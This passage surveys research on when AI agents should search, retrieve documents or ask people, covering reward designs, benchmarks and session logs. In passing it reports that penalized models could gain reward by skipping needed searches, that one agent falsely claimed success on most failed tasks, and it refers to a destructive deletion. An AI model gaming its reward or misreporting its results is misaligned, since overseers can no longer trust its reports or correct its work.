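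In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues used confidence during training instead. They measured a model's confidence as the lowest probability it assigned to any token in its search queries. They rewarded an answer only if it was correct and, when the model had searched, its confidence was above 0.4. Across seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 34.4% correctly, compared with 30.9% for one trained without the confidence condition. By their measures, over-searching fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, while under-searching fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The method therefore seems to have improved the model's answers more than it reduced unnecessary searches, which makes sense because a model can be sure how to word a query without being sure that it needs to search.

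Developers can also penalize searches directly. In a basic version, a model that makes $n$ searches receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,n & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several flaws in such penalties. Someone has to tune the size of the penalty by trial and error. The reward doesn't show which searches were unnecessary. And a model can get a higher reward by skipping searches it needs or by packing more into each query.

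The penalty plays the same role as $C$ in the rule, so an ideal learner would give up only searches whose benefit was smaller than the penalty. The trained models also gave up searches that were worth making. Two 3-billion-parameter models trained with the penalty got 11% and 13% fewer correct answers than models trained to search without it. That loss is larger than the penalty for two searches on every question, and the limit was three. Lin and colleagues' breakdown of the errors is consistent with this, since the penalized models often answered from memory when they didn't know the answer.

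### A separate judgment in AdaSearch

AdaSearch separates the decision to search from the work of answering. Training has two stages:

1. The model practices answering questions under two sets of instructions, one that allows only memory and one that allows searches. It earns a reward for each correct answer, with no penalty for searching.
2. The model answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that the model knows enough. Otherwise it gets "no". The model then learns to predict the label, writing out its reasoning first.

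When a user asks a question, the model first judges whether it knows the answer, then follows the instructions for that case. Labels based on several attempts per question depend less on luck than labels based on a single pair of runs. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions. The awareness score is the F1 score for deciding that memory is enough, so a model that always searches scores zero.

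| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B: correct | Qwen2.5-3B: awareness | Llama 3.2 3B: correct | Llama 3.2 3B: awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.1% | 23.1 | 29.6% | 29.6 |
| Search, no penalty (Search-R1) | 38.1% | 0.1 | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| Search with basic penalty | 33.2% | 47.3 | 36.2% | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 39.0% | 60.6 |

AdaSearch did better than the penalty on both measures, but Search-R1, which searched on nearly every question, gave the most correct answers. AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about 2 points less accurate. If Search-R1 made one search per question, AdaSearch would be the better choice only when a search costs more than about 5% of the value of a correct answer. If Search-R1 made two, the threshold would be about half that. A quick text search probably costs less than this for any task that matters to someone, but several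 minutes of browsing by an agent could easily cost more.

Newer training methods may avoid the trade-off. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the same question sets, *Search-G1* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model answered 47.5% of questions correctly with 2.5 searches per question. Search-R1 reached 42.2% with 3.2 searches.

The written reasoning shows a user the model's stated reason for not searching. Like the Replit agent's account of its motives, it shouldn't count as proof of the real cause.

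### Optional retrieval in mathematics

Most questions in *Search Wisely* and AdaSearch called for facts. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, where a model more often needs to reason than to look up a fact. The model attempted problems with no retrieval, with passages added to every problem, and with an optional search tool. The table shows the share of problems solved.

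| Set of problems | No retrieval | Constant retrieval | Optional retrieval | Problems on which the model searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition level) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% | 38.8% |

Retrieving every time lowered both scores, while letting the model choose when to retrieve raised them. On MATH-500, the model searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest, so its choices partly reflected which problems it could not solve without searching.

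But the retrieved passages don't seem to have caused the gain. On MATH-500, the model solved 32 more of the 500 problems when it had the optional tool. Shakya and colleagues report that retrieval helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25. If the model searched in all 50 of those cases, the whole net gain came from problems on which it didn't search. On the hardest problems, where it searched most, it solved 21.6% with the tool and 23.9% without it.

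The researchers report that the model solved 63.7% of the problems on which it chose not to search, 19.5 points more than the version without retrieval solved across all problems. But the problems it didn't search on were easier. The researchers' figures imply that the version without retrieval solved about 53% of them, so the difference on the same problems is nearer 10 points. The researchers think that being able to search made the model reflect on what it knew. The instructions also differed between the two versions, which could have affected the results. A search tool that always returned nothing would help separate these explanations.

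Retrieval did supply a missing fact in some cases. One problem depends on factoring $x^4+4$. Without retrieval, the model assumed that the expression couldn't be factored and got the wrong answer. With retrieval, it searched for "factor x^4+4 over integers (Sophie Germain)" and found the factors. The Sophie Germain identity is the formula it needed, so the model already knew what to search for, as GPT-5 seemed to in LongDA.

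### Looking something up partway through a task

Software tasks differ from questions in that the need for information often appears only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of these details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that decides whether to look things up only at the start would therefore miss most of the information it needs.

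Even with exploration, the agents asked too little or asked the wrong things. With every detail supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing details, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Part of this drop occurs because an agent must find every missing detail to pass. An agent that found each one 61% of the time would find all four in a task only 14% of the time, if the chances were independent. The missing details existed only in the simulated person's records, so the test measures when agents ask for help, not how well they use documentation.

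Software also gives feedback, which a trivia question doesn't. An agent can therefore try a reversible step first and look it up only if the step fails. This saves the search when the first attempt works, and a bad page can't spoil an attempt that has already succeeded. But the agent has to notice the failure. If it notices a fraction $d$ of its failures and can undo them for free, its expected result is

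$$\left[p + (1-p)\,d\,g\right]V - (1-p)\,d\,C$$

With the illustrative values for the chart setting, looking it up first is worth $0.675, and trying first is worth more only if $d$ is above about 78%. For the deletion, trying first makes no sense because the damage would come before the lookup.

Current agents may be well below that figure, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 in VLAA-GUI wrongly claimed success on most of the tasks it failed. That share somewhat overstates the problem because it leaves out failures that the agent noticed and repaired. Still, detecting failure seems to matter at least as much as search. When Han and colleagues added parts of VLAA-GUI to another agent and ran it on 60 OSWorld tasks, the completion checker raised success by 3.8 percentage points, while the searcher raised it by 0.8, or half a task. These differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the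 slide-number example, in which the agent searched only after the checker had rejected its work.

Searching after every failure is a poor rule because failed attempts are a normal part of exploring. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) argues against treating every error or repeated action as a problem. In VLAA-GUI, if the same action has no visible effect twice, the agent has to switch methods, for example from a keyboard shortcut to a menu. If the same screen comes up three times, it has to change its whole strategy. Neither rule requires a search. The agent searches only when it is unsure of a procedure and expects a tutorial to exist. In OS-Symphony, by contrast, repeated actions can prompt a search.

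### What agents do in real sessions

Records of real work show that coding agents seldom turn to documentation after a failure. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 sessions in which developers used such agents. They found 3,033 cases of an agent reading, searching for or writing documentation. The agents started 70.2% of these on their own initiative or in the course of their work, 20.4% followed a user's instruction, and only 7.5% followed a failure. After 2,034 failed commands, builds and tests, the agents responded first as follows:

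| First response to a failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Read code | 31.0% |
| Repeat the same action | 19.9% |
| Edit something directly | 15.3% |
| Search the code | 12.3% |
| Read documentation | 5.4% |
| Ask the user | 0.4% |

(In most of the remaining cases, the agent took no recovery action that the researchers could identify.)

The agents seem to search too little, but the records can't establish that. In a software project, the code is often a better guide to an error than the documentation. Gao and Chen could also see only files in the project, so they would have missed any visit to a library's website. Most of what they counted as documentation was instruction files such as AGENTS.md and the agents' own notes, and 1.3% was reference pages for programming interfaces. The agents fixed the problem in 7 of the 11 cases where they read documentation first and the outcome was visible,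 compared with 48 of 192 where they repeated the action. Gao and Chen rightly draw no conclusion from so few cases.

A log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. As with the PocketOS deletion, finding out would require rerunning the agent from the same point with and without a lookup. Doing this at each failure would produce labels like Kim's for the steps of a procedure, but none of these studies did so.

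Agents rarely ask people for help either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-use agents with simulated users who sometimes leave out a requirement. On requests for information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of such runs, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Even when a question addressed the missing requirement, the agent met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. In one failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. The value of $m$ in the rule should therefore reflect that people, like outdated pages, can mislead an agent.

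People also take longer to reply than a search engine does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who oversees many agents and isn't always available. Each agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail, or wait. It can also send a question, keep working, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. In such a system, asking early can delay an agent very little, although each question still takes some of the person's attention.

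### Functions the agent doesn't know exist

All of these triggers depend on a sign of trouble, such as low confidence, an error or an unchanged screen. An agent that doesn't know a function exists may get no such sign. For example, an agent that writes setup instructions because it doesn't know about PyCharm's "Store as project file" option would estimate a high $p$ for its own method. A label from paired runs could also fail to show that a lookup would have helped, if the check accepts the slower method as a success.

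The agent could instead search for the user's goal before starting any long task. If writing the instructions would take ten minutes, a search would add little time and could be worthwhile even if it only occasionally turned up a better method. For a two-click task, the same search would usually be a waste.
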